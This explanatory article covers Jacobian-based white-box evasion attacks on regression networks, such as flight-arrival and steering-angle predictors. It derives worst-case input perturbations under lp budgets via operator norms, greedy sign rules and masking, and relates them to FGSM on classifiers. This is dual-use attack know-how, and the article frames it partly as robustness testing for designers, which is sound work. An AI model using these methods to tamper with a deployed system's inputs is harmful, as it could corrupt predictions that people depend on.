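# Jacobian-based white-box attacks on regression networks

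## What does it mean to attack a network that predicts a number?

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous numbers, such as an arrival time, a steering angle or the temperature at each point of a map. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights. A Jacobian-based attack uses them to compute the Jacobian, the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each input value, and then to find the small change to the input that alters the output most. This is a form of evasion, because the attacker changes only the data that the trained network receives in use, not the network itself.

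Most research on evasion concerns classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) extended the Jacobian calculation to regression and tried it on networks that output images. *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) did the same for tabular data, where an input is a row of named quantities.

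One network that Gupta and colleagues attacked estimates when a flight will arrive. It takes ten continuous inputs, among them speed, distance, departure delay, an earlier arrival estimate and the coordinates of both airports, and four categorical ones, such as the airline. The network maps this list of inputs, x, to an estimate, f(x), of the true arrival time, y. An attacker who can tamper with the data feed replaces x with x + e, where the vector e is the perturbation and a budget ε caps its size. Without a cap the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could substitute another flight's data.

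### What a budget permits

The inputs come in different units, so measuring the size of a change requires a common scale. Gupta and colleagues subtracted each input's mean and divided by its standard deviation, so a step of 1 is one standard deviation of that input. If departure delays in the data had a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a step of 0.2 would be four minutes.

Three ℓp norms are the usual ways to add up steps in several inputs at once. The table shows each one for a budget of ε = 0.2 and the flight network's ten continuous inputs.

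| Norm | Size of e | All of the budget on one input | Budget spread evenly over ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute entries | 0.2 | 0.02 each |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.2 | about 0.063 each |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute entry | 0.2 | 0.2 each |

An ℓ1 budget limits the total change across all inputs, and an attacker who wants the largest effect tends to concentrate that change on very few of them. Balda and colleagues connect this budget with attacks that change a single pixel of an image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every input by the full ε. The ℓ2 budget lies between the two. Any perturbation that fits an ℓ1 budget also fits the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets of the same ε, so an ℓ∞ attack will look stronger than an ℓ1 attack at equal ε even if its method is no better. A claim of robustness therefore means little without the norm and the radius.

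Gupta and colleagues write the budget slightly more generally, as a limit on the norm of Σ^(−1/2)e, where Σ is typically the covariance matrix of the inputs. When Σ is diagonal, this again means dividing each component of e by the standard deviation of the corresponding input.

None of these budgets describes a realistic attacker. Changing the destination's latitude by 0.2 moves the airport, possibly to a place that has none, and a fifth of a step from one airline to another has no meaning. Gupta and colleagues make the second point too, and in some of their tests they leave the categorical inputs alone. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the ℓp model highly limited but defend it as a precise starting point. They argue that robustness to ℓp perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic ones, but that failure under ℓp perturbations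 almost certainly implies failure under realistic ones. The second claim seems weaker for tables than for images, because a perturbed row can describe a flight that could not exist. Whether it holds depends on which inputs the attacker may change.

### What counts as success

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls x + e an adversarial example for a classifier if e is within the budget and the predicted label differs from the true one, so an attack either succeeds or fails.

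An arrival time has no such boundary. Suppose a perturbation changes the estimate from 126 minutes to 126.4. It is hard to call that a failure. Some change is even desirable, since a network that predicted the same arrival time whatever the departure delay would be a bad network. Nguyen and Raff (2018) stress this point in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*. They also note that several provable defences for classifiers do not carry over to regression in any obvious way, because they rely on the prediction not changing at all under a small perturbation. So anyone who attacks a regression network must first decide what counts as success.

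The simplest decision is to have no pass mark and look for the largest shift:

maximise ‖f(x + e) − f(x)‖q subject to ‖e‖p ≤ ε.

Here p determines how to measure the perturbation and q how to measure the shift in the output. The choice of q matters only when the network has several outputs. Balda and colleagues observe that an attack on a regression network only has to push the output as far as possible. That is not enough in classification, because a perturbation that changes the output a lot may move the input away from the decision boundary and leave the label unchanged. The result of a regression attack is a shift of some number of minutes or degrees, and someone else must judge whether a shift of that size is harmful.

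Others choose a threshold t and count an attack as successful when the shift exceeds it. Deng, Zheng and colleagues did this in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) for networks that predict a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1. They set t at 0.3, reasoning that a deviation of that size could add up to a significant displacement of the car. This threshold is about three times the typical error of their models on clean images. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) uses the same definition with a minimum deviation θ, and *DTP-Attack* (2026) applies a threshold to errors in predicted trajectories.

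Given a threshold t, the attacker can instead look for the smallest perturbation that shifts the prediction by at least t. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) did this in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* for networks that estimate drowsiness or reaction time from brain signals. They required an upward shift of at least 0.2, which is stricter than requiring a shift of 0.2 in either direction. A defender can use the same kind of threshold to look for the largest radius within which no perturbation can move the prediction by more than an acceptable distance, as Zhang and Frank (2026) do in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*.

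A threshold is convenient because it yields a success rate, which resembles the figures for classifiers, but that rate depends on the threshold t. When Deng and colleagues raised their threshold, the success rates fell, and from 0.3 onwards they fell for all five attacks. A success rate of 90 per cent is therefore not very informative without its t, and rates from studies with different thresholds should not be compared directly.

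An attacker may also want the network to predict a particular value, such as an arrival estimate of exactly 140 minutes to claim a landing slot. The closer the prediction is to that value, the more successful the attack. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tests this kind of attack on California house prices, though with a Bayesian linear model rather than a network. An attack of strength 0.2 cut the average distance between prediction and target from 2.27 to 0.36. Meng and colleagues use "target attack" to mean a shift by a preset amount, while elsewhere the target is a value.

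### The true value or the clean prediction?

The formula above measures the shift from f(x), the network's prediction on the clean input. One could instead measure the distance from the true value, y, and the choice matters more than it may seem.

Suppose a network predicts that a flight will arrive after 126 minutes, and it actually arrives after 130. One perturbation raises the prediction by 5 minutes to 131, and another lowers it by 5 to 121. The two attacks are equally strong when measured from the clean prediction, but the first reduces the error from 4 minutes to 1, while the second increases it to 9.

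The argument for y is that people care whether an arrival time is wrong, not whether it differs from what the network would otherwise have produced. Gupta and colleagues choose y whenever it is available, because they want an attack that still works when the network is not very accurate. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) also uses y, in attacks that drive a network's ratings of the emotion in music away from the ground-truth annotations. Statisticians also tend to measure from the truth. The adversarial risk in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) is the expected worst squared distance between the perturbed prediction and the true function's value at the clean input. With a budget of zero, this becomes the ordinary squared error, so an inaccurate model has a high adversarial risk even without an attack.

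The main argument for using f(x) is that y is unknown when the network makes its estimate, since the flight has not yet landed. Balda and colleagues give the example of a network that colours grey photographs, for which the true colours are generally missing. They substitute f(x) for y, assuming that the network is a fair approximation. Zhang and Frank centre their guarantee on the model's prediction because the user can compute it at test time.

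Measuring from y also assumes that the true value stays fixed when the input changes. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge in a footnote that this is not strictly true and that they assume it for simplicity. For the flight network, it depends on what the attacker does. If someone falsifies the recorded delay by four minutes, the aircraft still lands at the same time. But holding the aircraft at the gate for four minutes changes y too, and a network whose prediction changes with it is working correctly.

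Some papers mix the two references, the true value y and the clean prediction f(x). Meng and colleagues state their goal as a prediction of at least y + t, but their algorithms and their success rate both use f(x) + t. If the clean prediction already exceeds y by at least t, the stated goal is met without any perturbation.

### Three error measures

Gupta and colleagues report three averages over a test set of K examples, with a perturbation eₖ for each example xₖ. The mean error under attack measures from the truth:

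(1/K) Σ ‖f(xₖ + eₖ) − yₖ‖q.

They abbreviate it MAE, and with a single output it is the familiar mean absolute error. The fooling error measures from the clean prediction:

(1/K) Σ ‖f(xₖ + eₖ) − f(xₖ)‖q.

By the triangle inequality, an attack cannot raise the mean error by more than the fooling error. For a network with one output, the increase equals the fooling error when every perturbation pushes the prediction away from the true value, and it is smaller when some perturbations push the prediction toward it. In the flight study, the two are almost equal for the Jacobian attack.

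The symmetric percentage error, SMAPE, compares an example's error under attack, a, with its error without attack, b, both measured from y. The example's score is 2(a − b)/(a + b). Doubling the error gives a score of 0.67, tripling it gives 1, and the score approaches 2 as b approaches zero. A very accurate network can therefore have a high score, which indicates a strong attack effect, even when the attack shifts its prediction by a tiny absolute amount.

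Gupta and colleagues also average only over the examples with a positive score. Suppose the two attacks above were made on two different flights, each with a clean error of 4 minutes. The flight whose error grew to 9 minutes scores 0.77, and the flight whose error shrank to 1 minute scores −1.2. The second flight is left out of both the sum and the count, so the reported figure is 0.77, while the average over both flights would be about −0.22. This makes no difference for an attack that always increases the error. But random noise reduces the error about as often as it increases it, so leaving out the reductions makes the noise look more damaging than it is. The first two measures are therefore safer for comparing an attack with random noise.

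### The gradient and the Jacobian

Derivatives measure how strongly a prediction reacts to each input. For a network with one output, the gradient is the list of derivatives of that output with respect to the inputs. The Jacobian J(x) extends this to several outputs. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j, so each row is the gradient of one output.

A toy version of the flight network is small enough to differentiate by hand. Let x₁ be the standardised departure delay and x₂ the standardised distance, and let there be two hidden units:

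h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The outputs are an arrival time f₁ = 3h₁ + 4h₂ and a fuel figure f₂ = 2h₁ + h₂. For a punctual long flight with x = (0, 1), both hidden units are positive, so the maxima drop out and f₁ = 3(2x₁ + x₂) + 4(x₂ − x₁) = 2x₁ + 7x₂. Similarly, f₂ = 3x₁ + 3x₂. The Jacobian at this input has rows (2, 7) and (3, 3).

For the perturbation e = (0.1, 0.1), multiplying J(x) by e gives a shift of 0.9 in arrival time and 0.6 in fuel. For e = (0.1, −0.1), which has the same size in every ℓp norm, the shifts are −0.5 and 0. The shift depends on the perturbation's direction as well as its size, and the attack exploits this.

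In general, the linearisation f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + J(x)e approximates the effect of a small perturbation e. In the toy network it is exact for both perturbations, because neither switches a hidden unit on or off. The linearisation holds only near x, and the Jacobian can be different at another input. For a delayed flight with x = (1, 0.5), the second hidden unit is off and the Jacobian has the rows (6, 3) and (4, 2), so arrival time is now most sensitive to delay. The derivative does not exist at the point where a hidden unit switches, and Gupta and colleagues assume that x is not such a point.

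In a real network, backpropagation computes these derivatives by multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, from the output back to the input. One backward pass gives the gradient of one output, which is one row of the Jacobian.

### What white-box access assumes

An attacker needs the weights to run that backward pass. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. The Jacobian calculation requires only the architecture, the weights and the input x, plus the true value y if the attacker wants to measure the output's distance from it. Black-box attackers can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

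Assuming that an outside attacker has full knowledge of the network is a strong assumption. Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should not rely on the mechanism staying secret. Weights can leak, and a defence that withstands an informed attacker should also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not follow.

Engineers can also use white-box access to search for their own model's worst case directly, since they have its weights. Gupta and colleagues present their attack as a tool for designers of safety-critical regression models. Random testing can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure. For a flight-arrival network, this use is probably more important than the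 hostile one, because the network's builders are best placed to compute its Jacobian.

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may have missed it. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats robustness measured by white-box attacks as an upper bound on the true worst-case robustness.

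## How does the Jacobian give the worst input perturbation?

An attacker who measures damage from the true value y looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise ‖f(x + e) − y‖q subject to ‖e‖p ≤ ε.

A solution exists for any network with the usual activation functions, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. It is hard to find because the network f is a complicated non-linear function, and a search that starts at x and moves uphill can stop at a local maximum instead of the global one. Gupta and colleagues add that judging a network's robustness means attacking a whole data set. Their flight data contain almost 740,000 test examples, so each attack must take little computation.

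### From the network to a matrix

Two approximations make the problem manageable. The linearisation f(x) + J(x)e replaces f(x + e), and the clean prediction f(x) replaces y, on the assumption that the network is roughly right. The prediction then cancels:

‖f(x + e) − y‖q ≈ ‖f(x) + J(x)e − f(x)‖q = ‖J(x)e‖q.

Of the whole network, only the matrix J(x) remains, or J for short. Now write e as εz, where z has an ℓp size of at most 1. Multiplying z by ε also multiplies Jz by ε, so the largest shift is

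ε × (the largest value of ‖Jz‖q when ‖z‖p ≤ 1) = ε‖J‖p→q.

The operator norm ‖J‖p→q is the largest output size in ℓq that J can produce from an input of ℓp size 1. In the linear approximation, the worst shift under a budget ε is ε‖J‖p→q, and a vector z that attains the norm gives the direction of the attack. This direction is the same for every ε.

Balda and colleagues derived this reduction for regression networks, with the ℓ2 norm on the output side. Gupta and colleagues allowed any ℓq norm there and listed explicit solutions for six pairs of norms. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) had already posed the matrix problem for the hidden layers of image classifiers. They call the solution z a (p, q)-singular vector of J.

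In problem (4) of the paper by Gupta and colleagues, "minimize" is a misprint for "maximize". The minimum is zero, which the attacker reaches by leaving the input unchanged. The paper's next sentence equates the optimal value with the operator norm, which is a maximum.

### One output

With a single output, J is the gradient g, q has no effect, and the prediction shifts by the sum of gᵢeᵢ over the inputs. If g = (3, −4), a small increase in the first input raises the prediction by three times that increase, and a small increase in the second lowers it by four times that increase.

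Under an ℓ∞ budget, each input can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the other changes. The attacker raises the first input by ε and lowers the second by ε, so e = (ε, −ε) and the prediction rises by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε.

Under an ℓ1 constraint, the two inputs share a single budget ε. Each unit of it shifts the output by 3 if used on the first input and by 4 if used on the second, so the second should get all of it. The perturbation is e = (0, −ε), which shifts the output by 4ε.

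Under an ℓ2 budget, the shift equals the length of g times the length of e times the cosine of the angle between them. The shift is therefore largest when e points along g, which gives e = (0.6ε, −0.8ε) and a shift of 5ε. In all three cases, the opposite perturbation lowers the prediction by the same amount.

Hölder's inequality covers these cases together. For any e, the absolute shift is at most ‖g‖p* ‖e‖p, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1, and some e always reaches this limit. The largest linear shift is therefore ε‖g‖p*. The norm ℓp* is the dual norm of ℓp: ℓ2 is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. Up to a sign that depends on whether the attacker wants a rise or a fall, Balda and colleagues give the best perturbation as

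eᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · |gᵢ|^(p*−1) / (‖g‖p*)^(p*−1).

For p = ∞ the exponent is zero, so the perturbation depends only on the signs of the gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for classifiers. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the input with the largest derivative.

The gap between the largest output shifts under the three budgets widens with the number of inputs. If the output's derivative with respect to each of n inputs is 1, the largest shifts are ε under ℓ1, √n·ε under ℓ2 and nε under ℓ∞. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, these are ε, 28ε and 784ε.

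### Several outputs

When a network has several outputs, their gradients can point in different directions. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the first input affects both outputs, and the second input affects only the second output.

The solutions rely on ‖Jz‖q being a convex function of z, which means that its largest value along any straight segment lies at one of the ends. *Computation of Matrix Norms with Applications to Robust Optimization* (Steinberg, 2005) uses this to solve every case with an ℓ1 budget. The vectors with an ℓ1 norm of at most 1 form a diamond, and each corner puts the whole budget on one input, either raising or lowering it. Every other point is a weighted average of corners, so some corner attains the maximum. Raising input j alone by 1 changes the outputs by column j of J, so the attacker puts the whole budget on the input whose column has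 the largest ℓq norm.

The columns of the example are (3, 4) and (0, 5). For 1→1, their sizes are 7 and 5, so the attacker changes the first input and shifts the outputs by 7ε in total. For 1→∞, the rule is to find the largest absolute entry of J, which is the 5 in the second column, so the attacker changes the second input. For 1→2, both columns have length 5, so changing either input has an equally large effect.

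*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) applies the 1→2 measure to networks that replace simulations of heat and coolant flow in nuclear systems. The length of a Jacobian column shows how far one input moves the entire predicted field. The paper argues that a network's susceptibility to attacks on a few inputs depends on how length is distributed among the columns, not on their overall magnitude. That seems too strong, because the largest linear shift under an ℓ1 budget of ε is ε times the length of the longest column. Doubling every column therefore doubles this shift without changing the distribution. The distribution does determine how much smaller the shift is when an attacker changes only a few inputs.

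When q = ∞, the size of the shift is the largest change in any one output, so the attacker can treat each output separately. The change in output i is row i times z, and its maximum is ε times the dual norm of row i. The attacker computes this maximum for every output and uses the perturbation that gives the largest one. For 2→∞, the rows have lengths 3 and √41, so the perturbation points along the second row, e = ε(4, 5)/√41, and the shift is about 6.40ε. For ∞→∞, the sums of the rows' absolute entries are 3 and 9, so the perturbation takes its signs from the second row, e = (ε, ε), and the shift is 9ε.

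The ∞→∞ and 1→1 solutions use the sum of absolute entries in each row or column, respectively. Khrulkov and Oseledets instead describe a search for the largest entry, which would give 5 in the example, although the ∞→∞ norm is 9.

For 2→2 the allowed vectors form a disc, which has no corners. The squared objective is ‖Jz‖² = zᵀJᵀJz, and in this example JᵀJ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). At a maximum on the unit circle, Lagrange's condition gives JᵀJz = λz, so z is an eigenvector of JᵀJ and its eigenvalue λ is the squared stretch. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 45, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 5. The leading singular vector is therefore (1, 1)/√2, with a stretch of √45, or about 6.71. A perturbation of the same length along (1, −1) shifts the output only a third as much, with a stretch of √5, or about 2.24. A standard singular value decomposition finds the leading vector for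 a small network, and power iteration finds it for a large one without storing J.

*A top nine list* (Lewis, 2023) proves formulas for all nine combinations of the 1, 2 and ∞ norms. Six are the cases just derived, the same six that Gupta and colleagues list. The other three require a search over sign patterns. The table applies all nine to the example.

| Norms (p→q) | What to look for in J | Best e, divided by ε | Largest shift, divided by ε |
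|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | column with the largest sum of absolute entries | (1, 0) | 7 |
| 1→2 | longest column | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 5 |
| 1→∞ | largest absolute entry | (0, 1) | 5 |
| 2→2 | leading singular vector | (1, 1)/√2 | √45 ≈ 6.71 |
| 2→∞ | longest row | (4, 5)/√41 | √41 ≈ 6.40 |
| ∞→∞ | row with the largest sum of absolute entries | (1, 1) | 9 |
| 2→1 | output signs u that make Jᵀu longest | (7, 5)/√74 | √74 ≈ 8.60 |
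| ∞→2 | input signs z that make Jz longest | (1, 1) | √90 ≈ 9.49 |
| ∞→1 | input signs z with the largest ‖Jz‖1 | (1, 1) | 12 |

The output norm affects which perturbation is worst, as well as how its effect is measured. Under an ℓ1 budget, changing the first input maximizes the total change in both outputs, while changing the second maximizes the largest change in any single output. The choice of norm depends on whether one very wrong output does more harm than several slightly wrong ones.

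### Why is the ∞→2 case hard?

The ∞→2 combination suits images because it caps the change to each pixel and measures the Euclidean distance between output images. It has no closed form, but by convexity the maximum occurs at a corner of the ℓ∞ box, where every input moves by exactly +ε or −ε. Reversing all the signs doesn't change the output's length, so the example has only two corners to check. The corner (1, 1) gives outputs (3, 9), with length √90, and (1, −1) gives (3, −1), with length √10.

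Checking every corner is practical for a few inputs but not for an image. Ten inputs give 512 sign patterns, if a pattern and its reversal count as one, while a 28 by 28 pixel grey image has about 10²³⁶ corners.

A cleverer exact method for all matrices is unlikely, because it would also solve MaxCut, the problem of dividing a set of points joined by lines into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, for example, each point can be given the sign +1 or −1 according to its group. The matrix then has one row per line, which subtracts the sign at one end from the sign at the other: (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, 0, −1). A row yields 2 or −2 if its line crosses between the groups and 0 otherwise, so the squared length of the output is four times the number of crossing lines. The corner (1, 1, −1) gives (0, 2, 2), with squared length 8, which corresponds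 to two crossing lines, the most that a triangle allows.

The same construction turns any such diagram into a matrix whose ∞→2 norm reveals the best division. MaxCut is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general algorithm. Steinberg proves that computing the operator norm is NP-hard whenever p is larger than q, which covers all three sign searches in the table. For ∞→2, even approximating the norm to within 2 per cent is NP-hard.

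The ∞→2 norm is hard to compute because the ∞→1 norm is hard to compute for matrices of the form BᵀB, and the ∞→1 norm of BᵀB is the square of the ∞→2 norm of B. Balda and colleagues cite a theorem by Rohn for the hardness of the ∞→2 norm, but according to Lewis, that theorem concerns the ∞→1 norm.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the problem may be easy for a particular Jacobian. If no entry of J is negative, as in the example, raising every input raises every output as far as possible, so the corner of all ones is optimal. The 2→1 search runs over the signs of the outputs, so a network with three outputs has only four patterns to check, even if it has a thousand inputs.

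For the general ∞→2 case, Balda and colleagues propose a greedy rule. It sorts the columns of J from longest to shortest and gives the first a plus sign. Each remaining column in turn gets the sign of its inner product with the signed sum so far, which makes the new sum as long as possible. In the example, the inner product of (3, 4) and (0, 5) is 20, so both columns get plus signs and the rule finds the correct corner.

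The rule can also miss the best signs. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (6, 1, 3) and (0, 5, −3), so its columns are already ordered from longest to shortest. The inner product of (6, 0) and (1, 5) is 6, so the second column gets a plus, and the sum becomes (7, 5). The inner product of this sum with (3, −3) is also 6, so the third column gets a plus. The resulting output change is (10, 2), with length 10.2, but the signs (1, −1, 1) give (8, −8), with length 11.3. The rule misses these signs because it fixes the second sign before considering the third column. Flipping single signs afterwards would correct this example, but not every one.

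Balda and colleagues note that their rule is not guaranteed to be optimal, but its result does have a lower bound. Adding a column with the reinforcing sign raises the squared length of the sum by at least the squared length of that column. The final squared length is therefore at least the sum of all the squared column lengths. This sum is also the average squared length over all corners, so the greedy perturbation always does at least as well as a random corner does on average.

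Semidefinite programming also gives a computable upper bound on the shift. The squared shift is a sum of terms (JᵀJ)ᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, and the method replaces the products zᵢzⱼ with the entries of a symmetric matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. The resulting problem is convex, and Steinberg reports that the bound exceeds the true norm by a factor of at most √(π/2), about 1.25. Balda and colleagues reject the method for large inputs because its computation grows with the sixth power of the input dimension.

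An engineer can also avoid the problem by measuring only the largest change in any single output, since the ∞→∞ problem has an exact solution. With m outputs, the perturbation from that solution achieves at least 1/√m of the best ∞→2 shift. This approach is reasonable for two or three outputs, but the guarantee is of little use for an output image with thousands of pixels.

### Choosing between e and −e

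Reversing a perturbation reverses its linear effect without changing the size of that effect, since J(−e) = −Je. So if e solves the linear problem, −e does too. The two rarely do equal harm to the real network's accuracy. The earlier flight was predicted to take 126 minutes and actually took 130, so lowering the prediction does more harm than raising it by the same amount. The linear problem misses this difference because it measures the change from the predicted 126 minutes instead of the actual 130. The network's curvature can also make one direction more damaging than the other.

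Gupta and colleagues break the tie by running the real network on each candidate x + e, computing the output's distance from y, and keeping the perturbation with the largest distance. If y is unavailable, they measure the distance from f(x) instead. This step involves no approximation and takes one forward pass per candidate. In the 1→2 example there are four candidates, since each of the two inputs can move up or down.

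The procedure works well when few directions tie. If the largest singular value occurs twice, however, a whole circle of directions ties, and they can't all be tested. The procedure also tests only exact ties. If one column has length 5 and another 4.99, the perturbation for the shorter column is never tested on the real network, even though it might do more damage there. Testing a few runners-up would take little compute.

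A larger loss comes from replacing y with f(x). Write r for the clean error f(x) − y. Balda and colleagues expand the squared error under the linearisation:

‖r + Je‖² = ‖r‖² + 2rᵀJe + ‖Je‖².

Setting y = f(x) removes the middle term. When this term is present, it matters most for small budgets, because it shrinks in proportion to ε while the last term shrinks in proportion to ε². The best small perturbation under an ℓ2 budget then points along Jᵀr, which need not resemble the leading singular vector.

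Suppose the clean error in the worked example is r = (3, −1), with length 3.16, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.1. The leading direction (1, 1)/√2 moves the outputs at right angles to the existing error, so the error grows by only 0.07, whichever sign the attacker picks. The direction Jᵀr is a multiple of (1, −1), which J stretches least, but it moves the outputs along the existing error, which grows by 0.22. The leading direction therefore adds only about a third as much error. Tie-breaking doesn't help, because (1, −1) is not among the candidates. The leading direction does more damage than Jᵀr only when the budget exceeds about 0.35.

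*Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for networks that map one function to another. The Jacobian-error direction Jᵀr lies close to the leading input singular vector only when the component of r along the corresponding output singular vector, multiplied by the singular value, is much larger than the other components weighted in the same way. An attacker who knows y could compute Jᵀr with one backward pass, scale it to the budget, and add it to the list of candidates.

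A network with one output, such as the flight network, avoids this problem because r is a single number and Jᵀr is a multiple of the gradient. The approximation can get only the sign wrong, and testing both signs corrects that. Replacing y with f(x) seems riskiest for networks with many outputs and large clean errors.

### Weighting by the input covariance

The closed forms above also work for the covariance-weighted budget of Gupta and colleagues, ‖Σ^(−1/2)e‖p ≤ ε, after a change of variable. Substituting e = εΣ^(1/2)z turns the budget into ‖z‖p ≤ 1 and the shift into ε‖JΣ^(1/2)z‖q. The attacker applies the closed forms to JΣ^(1/2) instead of J, then converts z back to e.

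With a diagonal Σ, this multiplies each column of J by the standard deviation of its input. For the earlier g = (3, −4), with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the weighted gradient is (6, −4), so the first input now matters more. Under an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation is about (1.66ε, −0.55ε) and the shift is 7.2ε. If the data are standardised, all the standard deviations are 1 and the weighting changes nothing.

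Off-diagonal entries matter when inputs are correlated. In flight data, for example, distance and the earlier arrival estimate presumably rise together. Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The ℓ2 budget then becomes a narrow ellipse, in which the inputs can move together by up to 1.38ε along (1, 1)/√2, but in opposite directions by only 0.32ε. For g = (3, −4), where moving the inputs in opposite directions would raise the prediction most without the correlation, the largest shift drops from 5ε to 1.84ε. The best perturbation is about (−0.33ε, −0.70ε). It lowers the first input even though that reduces the prediction, because lowering the second input alone by 0.70ε would exceed the budget.

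This arguably describes plausible data better than separate limits do, since it penalises combinations that rarely occur. The drawback is that an attack under an ℓ1 budget no longer changes just one input. The solution still puts the whole budget on one entry of z, but Σ^(1/2) spreads that entry over all the correlated inputs.

### Inputs that the attacker cannot change

An attacker may control the departure delay but not the airline. Gupta and colleagues describe such restrictions with a diagonal masking matrix D, which has 1 for each input the attacker can change and 0 for the rest. They replace Σ^(1/2) with DΣ^(1/2)D and solve as before. When Σ is diagonal, this deletes the columns of the forbidden inputs from the weighted Jacobian.

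Gupta and colleagues warn that computing the full attack and then setting the forbidden entries to zero is suboptimal. With one output, a diagonal Σ and an ℓ2 budget, the only problem is that the result doesn't use the whole budget. Let w = Σ^(1/2)g be the weighted gradient. The full solution is z = w/‖w‖2. Zeroing its forbidden entries leaves a vector that points along the allowed part of w but is too short. Rescaling it to length 1 gives exactly the solution of the masked problem. For g = (3, −4) with the first input forbidden and no weighting, zeroing gives (0, −0.8ε) and a shift of 3.2ε. Rescaling gives (0, −ε) and the best possible shift, 4ε.

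Other budgets behave differently even with one output. Under ℓ∞, the zeroed perturbation needs no rescaling because every allowed input already changes by the maximum amount. Under ℓ1, the full attack may change only a forbidden input, in which case zeroing leaves no perturbation to rescale.

With several outputs, zeroing and rescaling generally also fails under ℓ2, because a forbidden input can affect which output the full attack targets. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (2, 0, 4) and (0, 3, 0), and the third input can't be changed. The full attack moves along (2, 0, 4)/√20 and shifts the first output, mostly through the third input. Zeroing the third entry and rescaling gives the direction (1, 0, 0), which shifts the first output by 2ε. The best allowed direction is (0, 1, 0), which shifts the second output by 3ε.

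The masking formula can exceed the perturbation budget when Σ has off-diagonal entries. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the second must stay fixed, the matrix DΣ^(1/2)D lets the first move by 0.85ε. The original ℓ2 budget allows only 0.44ε, because one of two closely correlated inputs rarely changes alone. The masked attack therefore uses almost twice its stated budget. Replacing Σ with the covariance of the allowed inputs conditional on the fixed ones keeps the attack within budget.

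Sometimes the attacker may choose one group of inputs to change. Balda and colleagues consider the pixels of a colour image, where each pixel is a group of three values and the ℓ1 solution would change only one colour of one pixel. They divide the inputs into groups, allow each value in the chosen group to move by ε, pick the signs within each group by the greedy rule, and compare the results for all the groups. A single colour pixel doesn't need the greedy rule, since three values leave only four sign patterns to check. Most of the computation is in comparing the groups, which Balda and colleagues consider manageable only when there are few of them.

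## How do these attacks relate to sign-gradient and saliency-map attacks on classifiers?

A classifier's label has no useful derivative because it stays the same under most small changes to the input and then jumps. But the network chooses the label by computing continuous scores, usually one per class, and taking the class with the highest score. An attacker can differentiate any continuous function of those scores. The sign-gradient attack FGSM uses the training loss, the saliency-map attack JSMA uses the class outputs, and DeepFool uses the differences between scores. All three are older than the Jacobian attacks on regression networks, and each has a close counterpart among them.

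### The fast gradient sign method

The training loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. Training changes the weights to reduce it, while FGSM changes the input to increase it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, linearised the loss L around the input:

L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + ∇L · e,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. However many outputs the network has, L is one number, so finding the worst e is the one-output problem again, with ∇L in place of g. Under an ℓ∞ budget the solution is

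e = ε · sign(∇L).

It raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇L‖1 and takes one backward pass.

Goodfellow and colleagues justify the ℓ∞ budget by the precision of digital images. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. The small changes still add up, as in the earlier example where an ℓ∞ attack on 784 inputs shifted the output by 784ε. Random signs would typically shift it by only about 28ε, because most of the contributions cancel.

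On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack with ε = 0.25 made a shallow classifier mislabel 99.9 per cent of the test set and a multi-layer network 89.4 per cent. This ε is large, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people still read the altered digits easily.

For logistic regression, a classifier with a single linear score, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the budget because, for a given label, the loss always rises or always falls with the score. In a test on distinguishing 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. FGSM is also exact for linear regression, where the error after the attack is f(x) − y + g·e. The absolute error is largest when g·e has the same sign as f(x) − y and the largest possible size, ε‖g‖1.

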